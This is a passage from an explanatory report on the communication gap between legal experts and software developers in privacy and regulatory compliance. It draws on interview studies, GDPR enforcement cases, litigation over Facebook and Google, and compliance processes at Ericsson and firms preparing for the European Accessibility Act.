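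A second example limited the storage of user data in three tables to 30 days after collection. This looks much better because it specifies the number of days, when they start and which tables are covered. Nine developers could give technical details of how they would implement the requirements, such as a script that automatically deletes old records.

One coordinator, the head of a company, pointed out that such a script can miss copies in backups, and that restoring a backup can bring back a deleted form. For example, a customer submits a form on 1 March and the script deletes it on 31 March. On 2 April the server fails, and the team restores a backup from 30 March. This returns the form to the live system 32 days after collection. Even without the failure, the company would have kept the backup copy for too long.

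The coordinator offered this as an illustration, not as a report of an actual incident. It shows how lawyers and developers can both work carefully and still miss the problem, because a legal expert who does not know how the company makes backups will not mention them, and a developer who reads "the following tables" literally has no reason to look beyond the tables.

A clear requirement may still go to the wrong person, as with the third example shown to developers, which allowed a team to use certain data only for a particular experiment and not for advertising. Seven of the ten developers said they would not expect to receive such a requirement, because they had no control over advertising. A developer can stop a program from sending data to the marketing department, but cannot stop the department from asking someone else for a copy.

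### Why do developers answer privacy questions with encryption?

Security means protecting data from people who have no right to it. Privacy law also restricts what a company may do with data it holds legitimately. An online shop that encrypts its customers' addresses may still break the law if it uses them for advertising without permission. Encryption cannot prevent this because the shop has the key.

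When Horstmann and colleagues asked about privacy, eight of the ten coordinators talked about encryption and authentication (checking that users are who they say they are). Five developers also brought up security techniques, and one of them considered encryption the best guarantee a company could offer. Only one of the ten privacy experts, a chief information security officer, answered this way.

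The researchers noticed the confusion and began giving participants definitions of data protection, privacy and security, but saw no effect. They had already interviewed nine of the ten developers by then, so this provides almost no evidence about whether a definition would help developers.

Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021), in *I'm all Ears!*, show the same preference for security in more detail. They asked developers how they would apply six GDPR principles to an app through which patients consult doctors, and analysed 20 of the interviews. Almost all the developers knew techniques for integrity and confidentiality, the principle closest to security. But nine had no idea how to implement storage limitation (not keeping data longer than necessary), and eight had no idea how to implement purpose limitation (restricting the use of data for new purposes).

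In the same study, only three of the 20 developers were familiar with the GDPR, and they were the only participants from Europe. The 20 developers' uneven knowledge of the principles is more informative than whether they knew the law, because a developer can understand the idea of deleting old data without having heard of the GDPR.

Companies encourage the confusion between privacy and security. Seven of the coordinators in the study by Horstmann and colleagues said that security staff were also responsible for privacy. The GDPR also requires security, so a developer who answers a privacy question by describing encryption is partly right. But when a legal expert asks whether customer data are "protected", the developer can truthfully say yes without either of them mentioning what the company uses the data for.

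### Who decides what is "appropriate"?

Article 32 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to keep personal data secure, and Article 25 uses the same word for data protection by design. Klymenko and colleagues asked 16 interviewees what they understood "technical measures" to mean. Some said anything that reduces risk to an acceptable level. Others named hardware and software, techniques such as encryption and anonymisation, or controls on where data go.

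The legal interviewees were more inclined to point to specific technologies, including those named in the GDPR, while the technical interviewees talked more about vagueness and the compliance process. One might have expected lawyers to discuss principles and leave the technologies to engineers. A list of approved technologies may reassure a lawyer, but an engineer knows how much depends on how a team installs and maintains them.

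The interviewees gave different answers about who makes the decision. Lawyers interpreted the regulation, and a data protection officer might confirm that a particular technology met a requirement. Engineering managers passed decisions down to their teams, and senior management decided on some of the more advanced technologies.

A privacy architect at a German software company was interested in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. Another option was differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Both can protect people well, but the architect could not tell whether using them would help the company demonstrate compliance or avoid a fine. That is a legal question, and the company also has to decide whether the protection is worth the cost. If nobody considers the protection, its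 legal effect and its cost together, engineers will probably choose a familiar measure that nobody is likely to question.

Klymenko and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, LinkedIn searches and referrals, so the study is better evidence of the variety of arrangements than of how common each one is.

Most of the interviewees wanted more or better contact between the professions. A privacy engineer firmly disagreed, saying of the legal side that "they're not going to know how to do what I do". A data protection officer (DPO) partly agreed with the engineer, saying that companies appoint DPOs to bridge this gap. Both worked as go-betweens, so they had some interest in keeping that role. But they had a point, because a specialist who understands both subjects may settle a question much faster than a lawyer and a programmer could together.

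### Who checks the result?

Hardly any of the privacy experts Horstmann and colleagues interviewed checked for themselves whether developers had met their requirements. One barrister said the requirements normally go out "and then that's it". Eight of the ten experts relied on what other employees told them, and five said they lacked the technical skills to check themselves. Five knew of no process for verifying privacy requirements, although four said a regular audit might look at the issue again.

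Five experts considered the developers responsible for correct implementation, but the developers depended on the experts for a complete requirement. So an expert may trust a developer's word that access control works, while the developer assumes the expert would have mentioned any special rule about receptionists.

Some teams did run tests. Three coordinators created dummy accounts with different levels of access and checked what each account could see, and some participants mentioned code reviews. Such tests are useful, but they check the software against the requirement, so they miss anything the requirement leaves out. In the clinic example, a tester would log in as a receptionist, see the diagnoses, and report that the system works as planned. A legal expert watching the same test could spot the problem without reading any code.

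One technical lead had never seen a proper formal assessment of whether a finished system met its original privacy requirements, even at larger organisations. Smaller clients had not thought of doing one, and the lead suspected that clients did not really want to know the result.

### What do the two professions say about each other?

Six of the ten privacy experts said that developers saw them as an obstacle. One was "always seen as the blocker", and another felt like "the enemy". Yet only two developers described the experts as disruptive and lacking technical knowledge. Given these counts, experts may overestimate the hostility, though Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the relationship is adversarial. Developers may also have been polite because they knew the interview was about privacy. The researchers recruited people individually rather than as pairs of colleagues, so they could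 not compare two accounts of the same dispute.

Five of the experts complained that developers often did not understand the requirements or did not want to implement them. One legal coordinator had difficult negotiations with developers who refused to implement a requirement because it made no sense to them. Such a refusal may be reasonable from a developer's point of view, since someone who receives an instruction without context cannot easily tell an important legal duty from a lawyer's excessive caution.

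*Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) recorded much stronger feelings among six senior people, four systems engineers and two heads of academic software groups. The interviews took place at a technology conference before the GDPR applied. Five of the six saw privacy as a legal issue that the legal world had to settle before engineers could do their part. This surprised the researchers, since the EU had had a data protection directive since 1995. One engineer called it a "nightmare" to explain technical matters to a company lawyer and find out from her what the regulations were. Another complained of people who write legal definitions without understanding technical realities.

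Lawyers have in turn criticized engineers. Bednar and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by the legal scholars Birnhack, Toch and Hadar, which found that computer science textbooks still encouraged students to collect as much data as possible. Lawyers think engineers should take responsibility for privacy, but the engineers Bednar and colleagues interviewed mostly thought it was somebody else's responsibility. Ten of the 20 developers in Alhazmi and Arachchilage's study likewise said a separate team should look after it.

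A survey that accompanied the six interviews gives a more favourable picture. Of 124 engineers on the conference's mailing list, 63% felt responsible for building privacy into their systems and 66% said they could do so if they wanted, but 52% said they did not have the autonomy to do it. Many engineers seem to accept the responsibility without having the authority, so lawyers who think developers are indifferent may be blaming them for a manager's decision.

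More recent evidence from the legal side is limited. *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications*, a 2025 paper about a software tool, draws on interviews with 16 data protection officers and legal experts. One said that developers and lawyers did not communicate at all and lived in "two completely different worlds". The paper treats such problems as widespread, which 16 interviews cannot establish, and uses them to argue for better tools.

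### Common ground theory

Horstmann and colleagues explain the gap with common ground theory, which the psychologist Herbert Clark developed to describe how people understand each other. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. Speakers rely on it to decide what they can leave out. Two doctors can discuss a patient in abbreviations, but either would use different words with the patient's family.

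Common ground has two main sources. Communal common ground comes from assumptions about the groups a person belongs to, such as a profession, while personal common ground comes from direct experience with that person. A lawyer meeting a programmer for the first time has only the communal kind and has to guess what programmers generally know. After several projects together, the lawyer may know that this programmer always asks about backups but tends to forget about purposes.

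The theory fits the access control example well. The legal expert assumes that any developer will know what "access control" involves, which is true in a technical sense. The developer may assume that the legal department would have named the users if it mattered who they were. In conversation, a puzzled look or a quick question could correct both assumptions. With one-way communication, the assumptions go uncorrected, and because the two never deal with each other, they make the same wrong guesses on the next project.

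Experts also struggle to judge what laypeople do not know. Lawyers and developers are each experts in their own subject and laypeople in the other's, so either side can misjudge what the other does not know.

Horstmann and colleagues used the theory to interpret their interviews but did not measure how much common ground people had or test whether those with more of it built better software. Some of their findings also point to a simpler explanation. Six developers said their companies did not treat privacy as a priority, and seven participants across the three groups mentioned a lack of resources. A developer and a lawyer may understand each other and still fail to comply because a manager puts the release date first.

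Giving developers an expert to talk to should solve most of the problem if a lack of contact were its only cause. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried this with 30 professional developers in a laboratory. The developers worked for up to five hours on a health app, and three of their tasks raised GDPR issues. One was to delete a user's account, including the data in the backup. Another involved a search function that could easily reveal every patient's records to every doctor. The third involved sending advertisements, which required users' consent.

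One study compared three groups of ten developers. The first group's instructions didn't mention privacy, the second group was told to comply with privacy rules, and the third got the same instruction as the second and could also consult a privacy expert by chat. Of the 90 solutions, 79 did not comply with the GDPR. Developers attempted a compliant solution in 3 of 30 cases in the first group, 6 of 30 in the second and 8 of 30 in the third. Most developers had little confidence in their solutions, but only four of the ten who could consult the expert explicitly asked whether their work complied, and many were afraid of being a nuisance.

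Common ground theory can explain some of this, since the expert was a stranger in a chat window rather than a colleague. But developers who do not notice a privacy problem will not ask about it, however friendly the expert is. The laboratory setting may also have discouraged questions, because nobody had to deal with the app afterwards. With only ten people in each group, the difference between six and eight attempts means very little.

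### What if there is no lawyer to ask?

Many developers have no legal department. This is common in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers and whose code anyone may use and change. Companies build much of their commercial software from this code, so legal questions still arise.

Franke, Brantly and colleagues (2024) surveyed 56 open-source developers for *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*. Fifteen had consulted lawyers about the GDPR. Seven reported a positive effect and nine a negative one, so at least one must have been counted in both groups. Those in favour said lawyers clarified the requirements and prevented misinterpretations. The critics complained of delays and costs, and one called the consultation mostly a box-ticking exercise. Another had to change a design many times because the legal team struggled to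 interpret the GDPR.

That last complaint may have arisen because the lawyers didn't know the answer, not because they communicated poorly. If so, the most they could do was warn the developers that the design might have to change.

Others could not afford legal advice. One respondent said that legal help for a global open-source project would be extremely expensive, and another said that many projects cannot even pay the people who maintain the code. These respondents relied on training, online articles or their own judgment. One found many articles incomplete or wrong, and another saw "really no good way" to assess compliance. Franke and colleagues recruited 42 of the 56 respondents through open calls on Twitter and Reddit, so the proportion who had consulted a lawyer may not be typical.

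Developers now also ask chatbots about privacy. Horstmann, Naiakshina and Santos (2025), in *EDPB Public Consultation*, cite a study of how developers look for privacy information, *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), as evidence that developers prefer large language models to other online sources such as forums. A chatbot is cheap and always available, and developers can use it without worrying that they are bothering someone. But it can answer only the questions they think to ask. Horstmann, Naiakshina and Santos want the EDPB to publish short templates for common situations, such as creating user accounts or tracking website visitors, with good and bad examples, links to trusted sources and warnings about common misinformation.

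## Why do lawyers often not know what the system does?

Lawyers rely on engineers for facts about a system as much as engineers rely on them to interpret the law. A lawyer reviewing a system needs answers to five basic questions, and an engineer can answer each one honestly but still leave out something important.

| Question | Why the legal expert asks | What an engineer could easily leave out |
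|---|---|---|
| Which personal data does the system hold? | Stricter rules apply to some data, such as health data | A free-text box in which customers mention their illnesses |
| Where does it store them? | Extra conditions apply when data leave the EU | A support team abroad that can log in |
| What does the company use them for? | Each purpose needs a legal basis | Analysts who reuse old orders to predict sales |
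| Who else receives them? | The company needs contracts and must inform people | A ready-made piece of code that reports back to its maker |
| When does it delete them? | The company may not keep data longer than necessary | Backups, error logs and copies made for testing |

### Records and questionnaires

Article 30 of the GDPR requires most organisations to keep a record of their processing. The record must list the purposes, the categories of people and data, the categories of recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must also include the time limits for deletion and a general description of the security measures. The regulator can ask to see it at any time.

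Lawyers usually organise the record required by Article 30 of the GDPR by activity, such as "handling customer complaints", because the law attaches duties to purposes. The record does not have to name any databases. Engineers think of the same activity as a set of systems, which might include a web form, a mail server, a ticket database and a nightly copy in the company's data warehouse. A lawyer with a compliant Article 30 record may therefore not know which tables to ask about when a customer wants all their data deleted. Many companies add a data map, which is an inventory or diagram that shows where data enter, which systems store them and where they go next.

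A privacy team typically collects the facts for these documents by sending a questionnaire to the product owner or team lead. The impact assessment under Article 35 is more detailed, but it often starts with a similar form. The answers are correct, at best, on the day someone writes them. If a developer adds a date-of-birth field the following month, nobody has a reason to reopen the form.

People also answer a question as they understand it, which may not be what the lawyer meant. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a developer who knows that a cache, a temporary store that makes software faster, keeps data for 72 hours after deletion, but who thinks of this as a technical trade-off rather than a privacy matter. If a lawyer asks when the system deletes an account, such a developer might well answer "immediately". Keeping the data for three more days may be lawful, but a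 lawyer who doesn't know about it will put a false statement in the privacy notice.

In another of Gogoll's examples, the problem is harder to spot. An insurer's software converts addresses into map locations, which lets the make-up of each neighbourhood's population affect customers' risk scores. A data engineer regards this step as routine, so if a lawyer asked whether the company uses data on ethnicity, the engineer could sincerely say no.

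Gogoll argues that knowledge gets lost in such cases even when nobody hides anything. Developers know how the system behaves, managers know who uses it and under which rules, and a sound judgment requires both kinds of knowledge. When a developer raises a concern, colleagues may trust the technical part and discount the rest, because judging consequences is not the developer's job. A lawyer might then get the 72-hour figure without the warning that came with it. The argument is philosophical and concerns ethics more than law, and Gogoll does not measure how often this happens.

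### Facebook's bottle of ink

In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising and business division wrote a memo for the company's leaders about new privacy laws. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022) made the memo public in *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data*. The engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, which represented the company's open data systems, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle.

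They also wrote that without adequate control over how the systems used data, the company could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". Lawyers make that kind of commitment in privacy notices and in letters to regulators, and the GDPR's purpose limitation principle also depends on it. If data about a user's friends and data from an outside advertiser end up in the same table without labels, engineers cannot carry out a lawyer's promise to keep them apart.

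The engineers who wrote the memo warned that the company's inability to prove its control to regulators increased the risk of "mistakes and misrepresentation", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A Facebook spokesperson replied that it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the document that the company was failing to comply with privacy rules. The reply has some merit, since engineers who want money for a large project have a reason to describe the problem starkly. But they were writing for their own leadership about systems they worked on, so the memo is better evidence than most outside criticism.

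More evidence came from a lawsuit that users brought after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In March 2022 Daniel Garrie, a special master (an expert the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence), asked two longtime Facebook engineers what personal data some 55 internal systems might hold. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said he did not believe any single person could answer and that it would take "a significant team effort", according to the transcript reported by The Intercept (2022).

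Garrie suggested that someone must at least have a diagram. Zarashaw said that Facebook's engineers wrote few documents as they worked and that often "the code is its own design document". He said this had terrified him too when he joined.

In *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data*, a spokesperson for Meta, formerly Facebook, told Vice that nobody should be surprised if no single engineer can say where each piece of user information is. That is true, and probably just as true of any large bank or airline. But a lawyer needs only a current diagram, or a team that could work out the answer in a week. Zarashaw's remark about documents is therefore more troubling than the one about a single person, because almost no lawyer can read code that serves as its own documentation.

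The court file shows how long it can take to get the facts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022) sets out the history:

- In November 2019 the users' lawyers asked for all documents relating to the named plaintiffs, the individuals who represented the other users. Facebook handed over more than a million pages, most of them from the tool with which any user can download their own information.
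- In August 2020 Facebook's lawyer told the court that there was other information, some of it generated by Facebook and some received from third parties, and that the company had not claimed to have included all of it.
- In October 2020 a judge ruled that the users could also have data about their activity elsewhere and data that Facebook had inferred about them. Facebook produced nothing further in response.
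- In November 2021 Garrie ordered a list of the systems that might hold such data, with descriptions. Facebook supplied the list without the descriptions, and months of hearings with engineers followed.

By spring 2022, Facebook had used a classification tool to find 11,051 tables in Hive, its data warehouse, that might contain data about the plaintiffs. The two sides did not agree on how to sample them, so Garrie ordered the procedure Facebook had proposed. Facebook would disclose the column names of all the tables, each side would choose 250, and engineers would search those 500. Garrie excused Facebook from searching most of its other systems because the burden outweighed the likely value of the data.

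The company could find out a good deal once a court insisted, so "nobody knows" was too strong. The order is also a reason to be cautious about the testimony. Facebook had argued for years that it did not have to hand over these data and could not reasonably collect them, so it stood to gain if its systems looked impossible to search. In February 2023 Vince Chhabria, the judge in charge of the lawsuit, ordered Facebook and its outside law firm to pay about $925,000 for how they had resisted handing over evidence, including the plaintiffs' data. Meta had by then agreed to pay $725 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, and Chhabria approved the settlement later that year.

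The first list from Facebook's lawyers had no descriptions, and an outside expert needed three months of questioning engineers to get a usable account of the systems. This doesn't establish what the lawyers knew, because they may have understood the systems better than they disclosed to the other side.

### 400 systems without a deletion rule on file

In 2020 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, told the Danish data protection regulator that it had kept some personal data for longer than necessary. The regulator opened an investigation that November. For more than 400 systems, the bank could not document that it had set rules for storing and deleting personal data, or that anyone had deleted the data by hand. The systems held data on millions of people, according to *Danish SA* (2022), a notice from the regulator that the EDPB republished.

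The regulator based its case on Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. Some of the 400 systems may have deleted everything on time, for example because an engineer had set up automatic deletion years earlier and then left, but the bank would still have been unable to demonstrate it. A lawyer who cannot find out what a system does therefore has a compliance problem even when the system is working properly.

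Danske Bank's chief technology officer, Bo Svejstrup, replied that customers' data had been secure all along. He admitted that the bank should not have kept some of it so long, but called the task very complex and said that putting the deletion limits in place had taken a long time in certain systems. That is plausible for a bank. An old loan system may link a customer's address to payment records that the bank must keep for years under accounting law, so engineers cannot simply delete the whole row. They need a lawyer to go through it with them field by field.

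In April 2022 the regulator reported the bank to the police and proposed a fine of 10 million Danish kroner, about €1.3 million. According to Chambers, a guide to the legal profession, the Danish regulator can only recommend a fine, and the matter then proceeds as a criminal case. Headlines about GDPR fines tend not to distinguish between a fine the regulator has recommended and one a court has imposed.

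A similar Danish case did reach judgment. A district court fined the furniture chain ILVA, formerly IDdesign, 100,000 kroner for failing to delete old customer data, and the High Court later raised the fine on appeal. According to the NJORD Law Firm, the district court attributed the failure to an oversight, because the company had focused too narrowly on the IT systems it was still using. A questionnaire would probably have missed ILVA's data as well, because questionnaires go to the people who run a system, and an abandoned system may have nobody running it.

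Better tools would help lawyers learn what a system does. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of 78 people from US universities, government and industry. Participants said that large companies build their own compliance tools at great cost, while smaller ones ignore the requirements. They also described "symbolic compliance", in which a company's practices do not match its public statements or its audit reports, and they wanted better ways to inventory data. The report records participants' impressions rather than measurements. Even a scanner that finds every column of email addresses would not show why the company collected them.

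### Why would anyone avoid writing it down?

Danske Bank reported its own problem and then faced a criminal complaint. Other companies could conclude that it is safer not to look, or at least not to keep notes. Lawyers sometimes encourage this because of how lawsuits work.

During discovery in a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, including those that damage its own case. Discovery is especially broad in the United States, where it covers emails, chat messages and design documents. The main exception is legal privilege, which keeps communication between lawyers and clients confidential when its purpose is to obtain or give legal advice.

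Attorney-client privilege protects a communication but not the facts in it. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the app may keep deleted photos for a year, the company can probably withhold that email in a lawsuit. But the other side can still ask the engineer how long the app keeps deleted photos, and the engineer has to answer truthfully. Copying a lawyer on a message between two engineers does not make it privileged if nobody is seeking legal advice.

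There is a good case for this protection, because it helps lawyers get facts that employees would otherwise have good reason to withhold. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's chief lawyer had sent managers abroad a questionnaire about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The US Supreme Court held that privilege covered the answers, because a lawyer needs information from employees well below the top of a company to give sound advice.

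The same reasoning applies to an engineer who suspects that a product breaks the law. The engineer may be wrong about the law, and "this is illegal" in an email looks to a jury like a confession even if it was a guess. Facebook's memo described a technical problem for managers, but after it leaked, Tech Policy Press published an analysis arguing that it plainly contradicted the company's claims to comply with the GDPR. A lawyer at another company who read that analysis could advise engineers to raise such problems by phone instead of in writing.

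Privilege also depends on the country and the adviser. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU Court of Justice held that it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations, though national rules differ. A data protection officer who is not acting as a lawyer usually cannot offer it. Engineers cannot reasonably be expected to keep track of these differences, so they may be less frank with everyone.

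### Google's "Communicate with Care"

Google trained its employees in what to put in writing, in a program called "Communicate with Care". The US Department of Justice, which sued the company over its dominance in internet search, said that the program taught employees to add a lawyer, a privilege label and a request for advice to sensitive business emails, and that the lawyers often never replied. Google answered that it teaches employees about privilege and when to seek legal advice, as other companies do.

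In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in that case, wrote that he was "taken aback" by the lengths to which the company went to avoid a paper trail. He found that it had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create "bad" evidence. He also faulted Google for relying on employees to save relevant chat messages, which otherwise disappeared after a day. But he imposed no sanctions, because they would not have changed his decision on the main claims. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in a separate case about advertising technology, wrote that Google's misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable". She did not impose sanctions either, because she had already found against the company on the surviving evidence.

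Both cases were about competition law, and the sensitive emails mostly concerned business deals, so the cases are not evidence that Google's engineers kept facts about data from its lawyers. If anything, the lawyers received too many emails. A lawyer copied into hundreds of emails just for the sake of the label will have trouble spotting the one in which an engineer really needs an answer.

### Meta's research on young users

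Allegations against Meta concern what its researchers could record about the company's products. In September 2025, current and former employees gave the US Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked the research after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. According to the documents, the company suggested that researchers could reduce legal risk by involving lawyers, so that privilege would cover the work, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

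Meta said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality division studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. That number shows that research continued, but it does not settle the dispute over what researchers could write in their studies.

The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold certain messages between its lawyers and researchers as privileged. The District of Columbia had sought the messages in its lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users of its social networks. Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. In her reading, lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to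 reduce the company's liability. Meta disagreed, saying that the discussions were routine and appropriate and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

The ruling decided only who may see some documents, and the District would need to prove much more to establish that Meta committed fraud. It is also not obvious where proper advice ends. A lawyer improves a report by telling a researcher not to write "illegal" when the researcher means "worrying". But if the lawyer has the finding itself removed, the next engineer who works on the product will not know about the harm.

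### What caution costs engineers

A company can forfeit privilege by circulating legal advice too widely, so lawyers tend to restrict it to a few people or give it by phone. The developer is then told not to store a field, but not why. If the developer has left two years later and a new colleague sees a use for the field, nobody can find out why it is missing. Developers interviewed by Horstmann and colleagues complained of requirements without context, though nobody asked them whether privilege was the cause.

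An engineer who has learned to write vague phrases like "opportunity for improvement" instead of the accurate "we never delete this" also hides the problem from the company's own lawyer. The lawyer might still find out in conversation, but only if they know which sentence to ask about.

European law limits how far a company can take this approach. The company must give its Article 30 record to the regulator on request, and Danske Bank got into trouble for having too little in writing. A sensible compromise is to separate facts from advice. Engineers can record which table holds what, and for how long, in a document that any colleague may read, and leave out their guesses about the law. They can ask the lawyer separately whether the retention period is lawful. The other side in a lawsuit could obtain the factual record, but it could also get most of those facts by questioning the engineers.

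This does not remove the conflict entirely, because some facts are damaging however neutrally an engineer states them. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit may not want an engineer to write "The system keeps deleted messages for three years," even though the sentence contains no legal opinion. But the lawyer cannot get that period shortened without knowing about it.

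## How does legal knowledge reach the teams in a large organisation?

A lawyer and a developer who work on the same product can settle the meaning of a phrase in one conversation, but in a large company many teams need the answer at once. Suppose a company has 100 products with five development teams each, and a new law raises one question per team. At an hour per question, one legal expert would need about three months to answer all 500, and some teams would have released their software by then. If the teams decided for themselves, their answers could differ as much as those of the 52 programmers who implemented the same speed limit.

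The large companies that researchers have studied do at least some of the interpretation of the law centrally and pass the result on to teams as internal requirements. Because these requirements have to fit every product, they can be almost as general as the law.

### Five levels at Ericsson

*Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development* (Usman, Felderer and colleagues, 2020) traced how legal knowledge reaches teams at Ericsson, a Swedish telecommunications company that has to comply with laws such as the GDPR and with industry standards. A central unit writes the requirements for all of the company's products, of which there are more than 100. The researchers focused on one large product, whose sub-systems come from teams in different places. They held a three-hour workshop with six practitioners and separately interviewed a test manager and the person who writes the central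 requirements. None of the eight had a legal job title.

| Level | What it does | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Central unit | Writes requirements for all products, and design rules that help teams implement them | The requirements are abstract, and it is sometimes hard to see which design rule belongs to which requirement |
| Product management | Selects the requirements that apply to a release | Compliance competes with the features that customers want |
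| System management | Identifies the affected sub-systems and adds explanations | Someone has to work out what a general requirement means for this product |
| Sub-system development | Builds the software | Developers have little time for compliance and know these requirements less well than the business ones |
| Verification | Tests the result and reports which sub-systems comply fully, partly or not at all | Testers and developers do not coordinate enough |

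Usman and colleagues sorted the problems by type rather than by level, and some, such as lack of time, affect several levels.

All the participants had trouble interpreting the central requirements for their own product, and they considered this the hardest part of compliance work. For example, a central requirement might be to delete personal data that a product no longer needs. For a billing system, someone has to check how long accounting law requires the company to keep invoices. For software in a mobile phone mast, someone has to decide whether a log of device numbers contains personal data. The central unit can't answer both questions in a single requirement, so it leaves them to people further down the organisation, who may not realise they are making a legal decision.

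Units sometimes interpreted the same requirement differently and then disagreed about what to expect from each other. This is a particular problem between developers and testers, who may discover the disagreement only once the code is finished. The workshop participants wanted to build on the system managers' explanations and write a shared interpretation of the requirements for the product.

The workshop itself seems to have helped. Participants filled in a form for each of their compliance tasks, stating what they needed, who supplied it and who used the result. When they presented the 11 completed forms to one another, they learned what the other roles were struggling with. A company could run the same exercise in an afternoon, but Usman and colleagues didn't check whether it changed how anyone worked afterwards.

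Ericsson's development teams receive business requirements as use cases, which describe what a user does with the product. Compliance requirements arrive separately, so a team that plans its work around use cases can easily leave compliance until last.

### How three enterprises analysed the European Accessibility Act

Before a central unit can write requirements, the company has to work out what a new law means for it. *Regulatory Requirements Engineering in Large Enterprises* (Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, 2024) examines this step for the European Accessibility Act. The Act requires products and services such as smartphones, ticket machines, online shops and consumer banking to be accessible to people with disabilities. It is a directive, so each EU member state implements it through its own legislation. It has applied since June 2025, and the companies were still preparing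 for it at the time of the study.

The researchers use the term regulatory impact analysis for the company-wide process of coordinating how a company implements a law and writing internal requirements for many products. They interviewed nine experts, in groups of three, from one telecommunications company and two financial companies. Each company had more than 10,000 employees and operated in several countries.

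Each of the three companies formed a group of six to 11 people. The groups included technical experts, lawyers or compliance staff, accessibility specialists, representatives of countries or product lines, and people who knew how the company's systems fit together. In all three, people outside the legal and compliance departments started the process. Kosenkov and colleagues do not explain why. Accessibility has long had its own specialists and technical guidelines, so non-lawyers may have noticed this law sooner than they would notice a new rule on, say, data transfers.

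The analysis had four goals:

- to give senior management an overview of the Act's effects across countries and products
- to make compliance efficient, for example by sharing training and audits
- to help people plan time and costs
- to settle who would maintain compliance afterwards

These are mostly managers' goals. An interviewee at the telecommunications company said that the analysis was not for product managers and was not meant to tell them what to do. A developer who later received the results would have been right to find them of little practical use, since the group had written them for someone else.

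The companies divided the work differently, but all of them carried out five activities:

1. Legal experts summarised the Act and sorted its provisions.
2. The group worked out where the Act applied, first by identifying the affected units and then by asking those units for details.
3. The group and the units compared the current state of the products with what the Act required.
4. The group chose company-wide measures, such as policies and training, and reviewed what the units planned to do themselves.
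5. The group estimated the extent or cost of the work.

Suppose lawyers reviewing a bank's mobile app conclude that the Act covers consumer banking. A colleague who knows the organisation points out that the login screen comes from a different department, which also builds software for business customers. An accessibility specialist finds that the screen does not work with screen readers, which read displays aloud to blind users. The group decides to fix the screen once for every app that uses it. If nobody had known which department owned the screen, the lawyers' correct reading of the Act would not have reached the people who could fix the screen. Interviewees at one of the financial companies described this risk of missing the responsible team.

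The groups used three kinds of artefact. Regulatory artefacts are texts from outside the company, such as the Act, national laws, their preparatory documents and technical standards. Interpretation artefacts record how these texts apply to the company, for example in a table that matches provisions to products. Compliance artefacts, such as policies, design guidelines and ready-made software components, guide people in complying.

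Interpretation artefacts caused the most friction between the professions. At the telecommunications company, the group passed one table back and forth several times because of the "legal way of describing things", until it was practical for non-lawyers. At one of the financial companies, staff had to use templates to send information to the legal side. The interviewees considered these too general for the analysis and useful only to the legal department. They wanted to redesign the template but would need the lawyers' agreement, because the lawyers received it.

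Ready-made components can help distribute legal knowledge, because a developer can use an accessible button without reading the Act. Both financial companies offered such components, but their interviewees warned that teams still needed training to combine them properly. For instance, a screen reader may announce the buttons on a page in an order that makes no sense, even if each button is accessible.

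Three of the eight challenges that Kosenkov and colleagues list concern expertise. Companies had to process many regulations at once, some of which conflicted, and they needed several kinds of expert to do it. One interviewee asked how developers could be experts on accessibility, the GDPR and sustainability at the same time. Much of the knowledge was also undocumented. When the researchers asked a legal expert how they knew that a provision applied, the expert cited many years of work with the industry's regulation. The legal experts in two of the companies could not clearly explain their method, which makes it hard to hand the work to a colleague, let alone to an engineer.

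Three more challenges arose when the group passed on its results. The analysis followed a fixed plan, while the development teams worked in short cycles and set many of their own priorities. Teams also found it hard to apply the results. Finally, people further down the organisation reinterpreted the Act for their own products, and the companies had no method for keeping these interpretations consistent.

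The last two challenges were measuring compliance and maintaining it. At least one of these companies seems to have lost knowledge of accessibility that it once had. An interviewee there said that the company had been good at accessibility 15 to 20 years earlier, but that "things slip away and disappear" without a structure for continuous work.

All nine interviewees had worked on the analysis, and none represented the development teams, which Kosenkov and colleagues planned to study next. The researchers did not examine whether the companies' products ended up complying with the Act.

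### Checks before release

A company can also let teams work as they like, then inspect what they produce. Kempe and Massey (2021), in *Perspectives on Regulatory Compliance in Software Engineering*, interviewed 15 developers, engineers and managers from 13 organisations. In 13 of the interviews, participants said their organisation checked compliance and caught mistakes during the release process. Teams in large companies could choose their own development method, but every product went through the same final steps, with standard documents and designated people who had to sign off. One engineer said that even a slight colour change in an email inbox went through every level of review.

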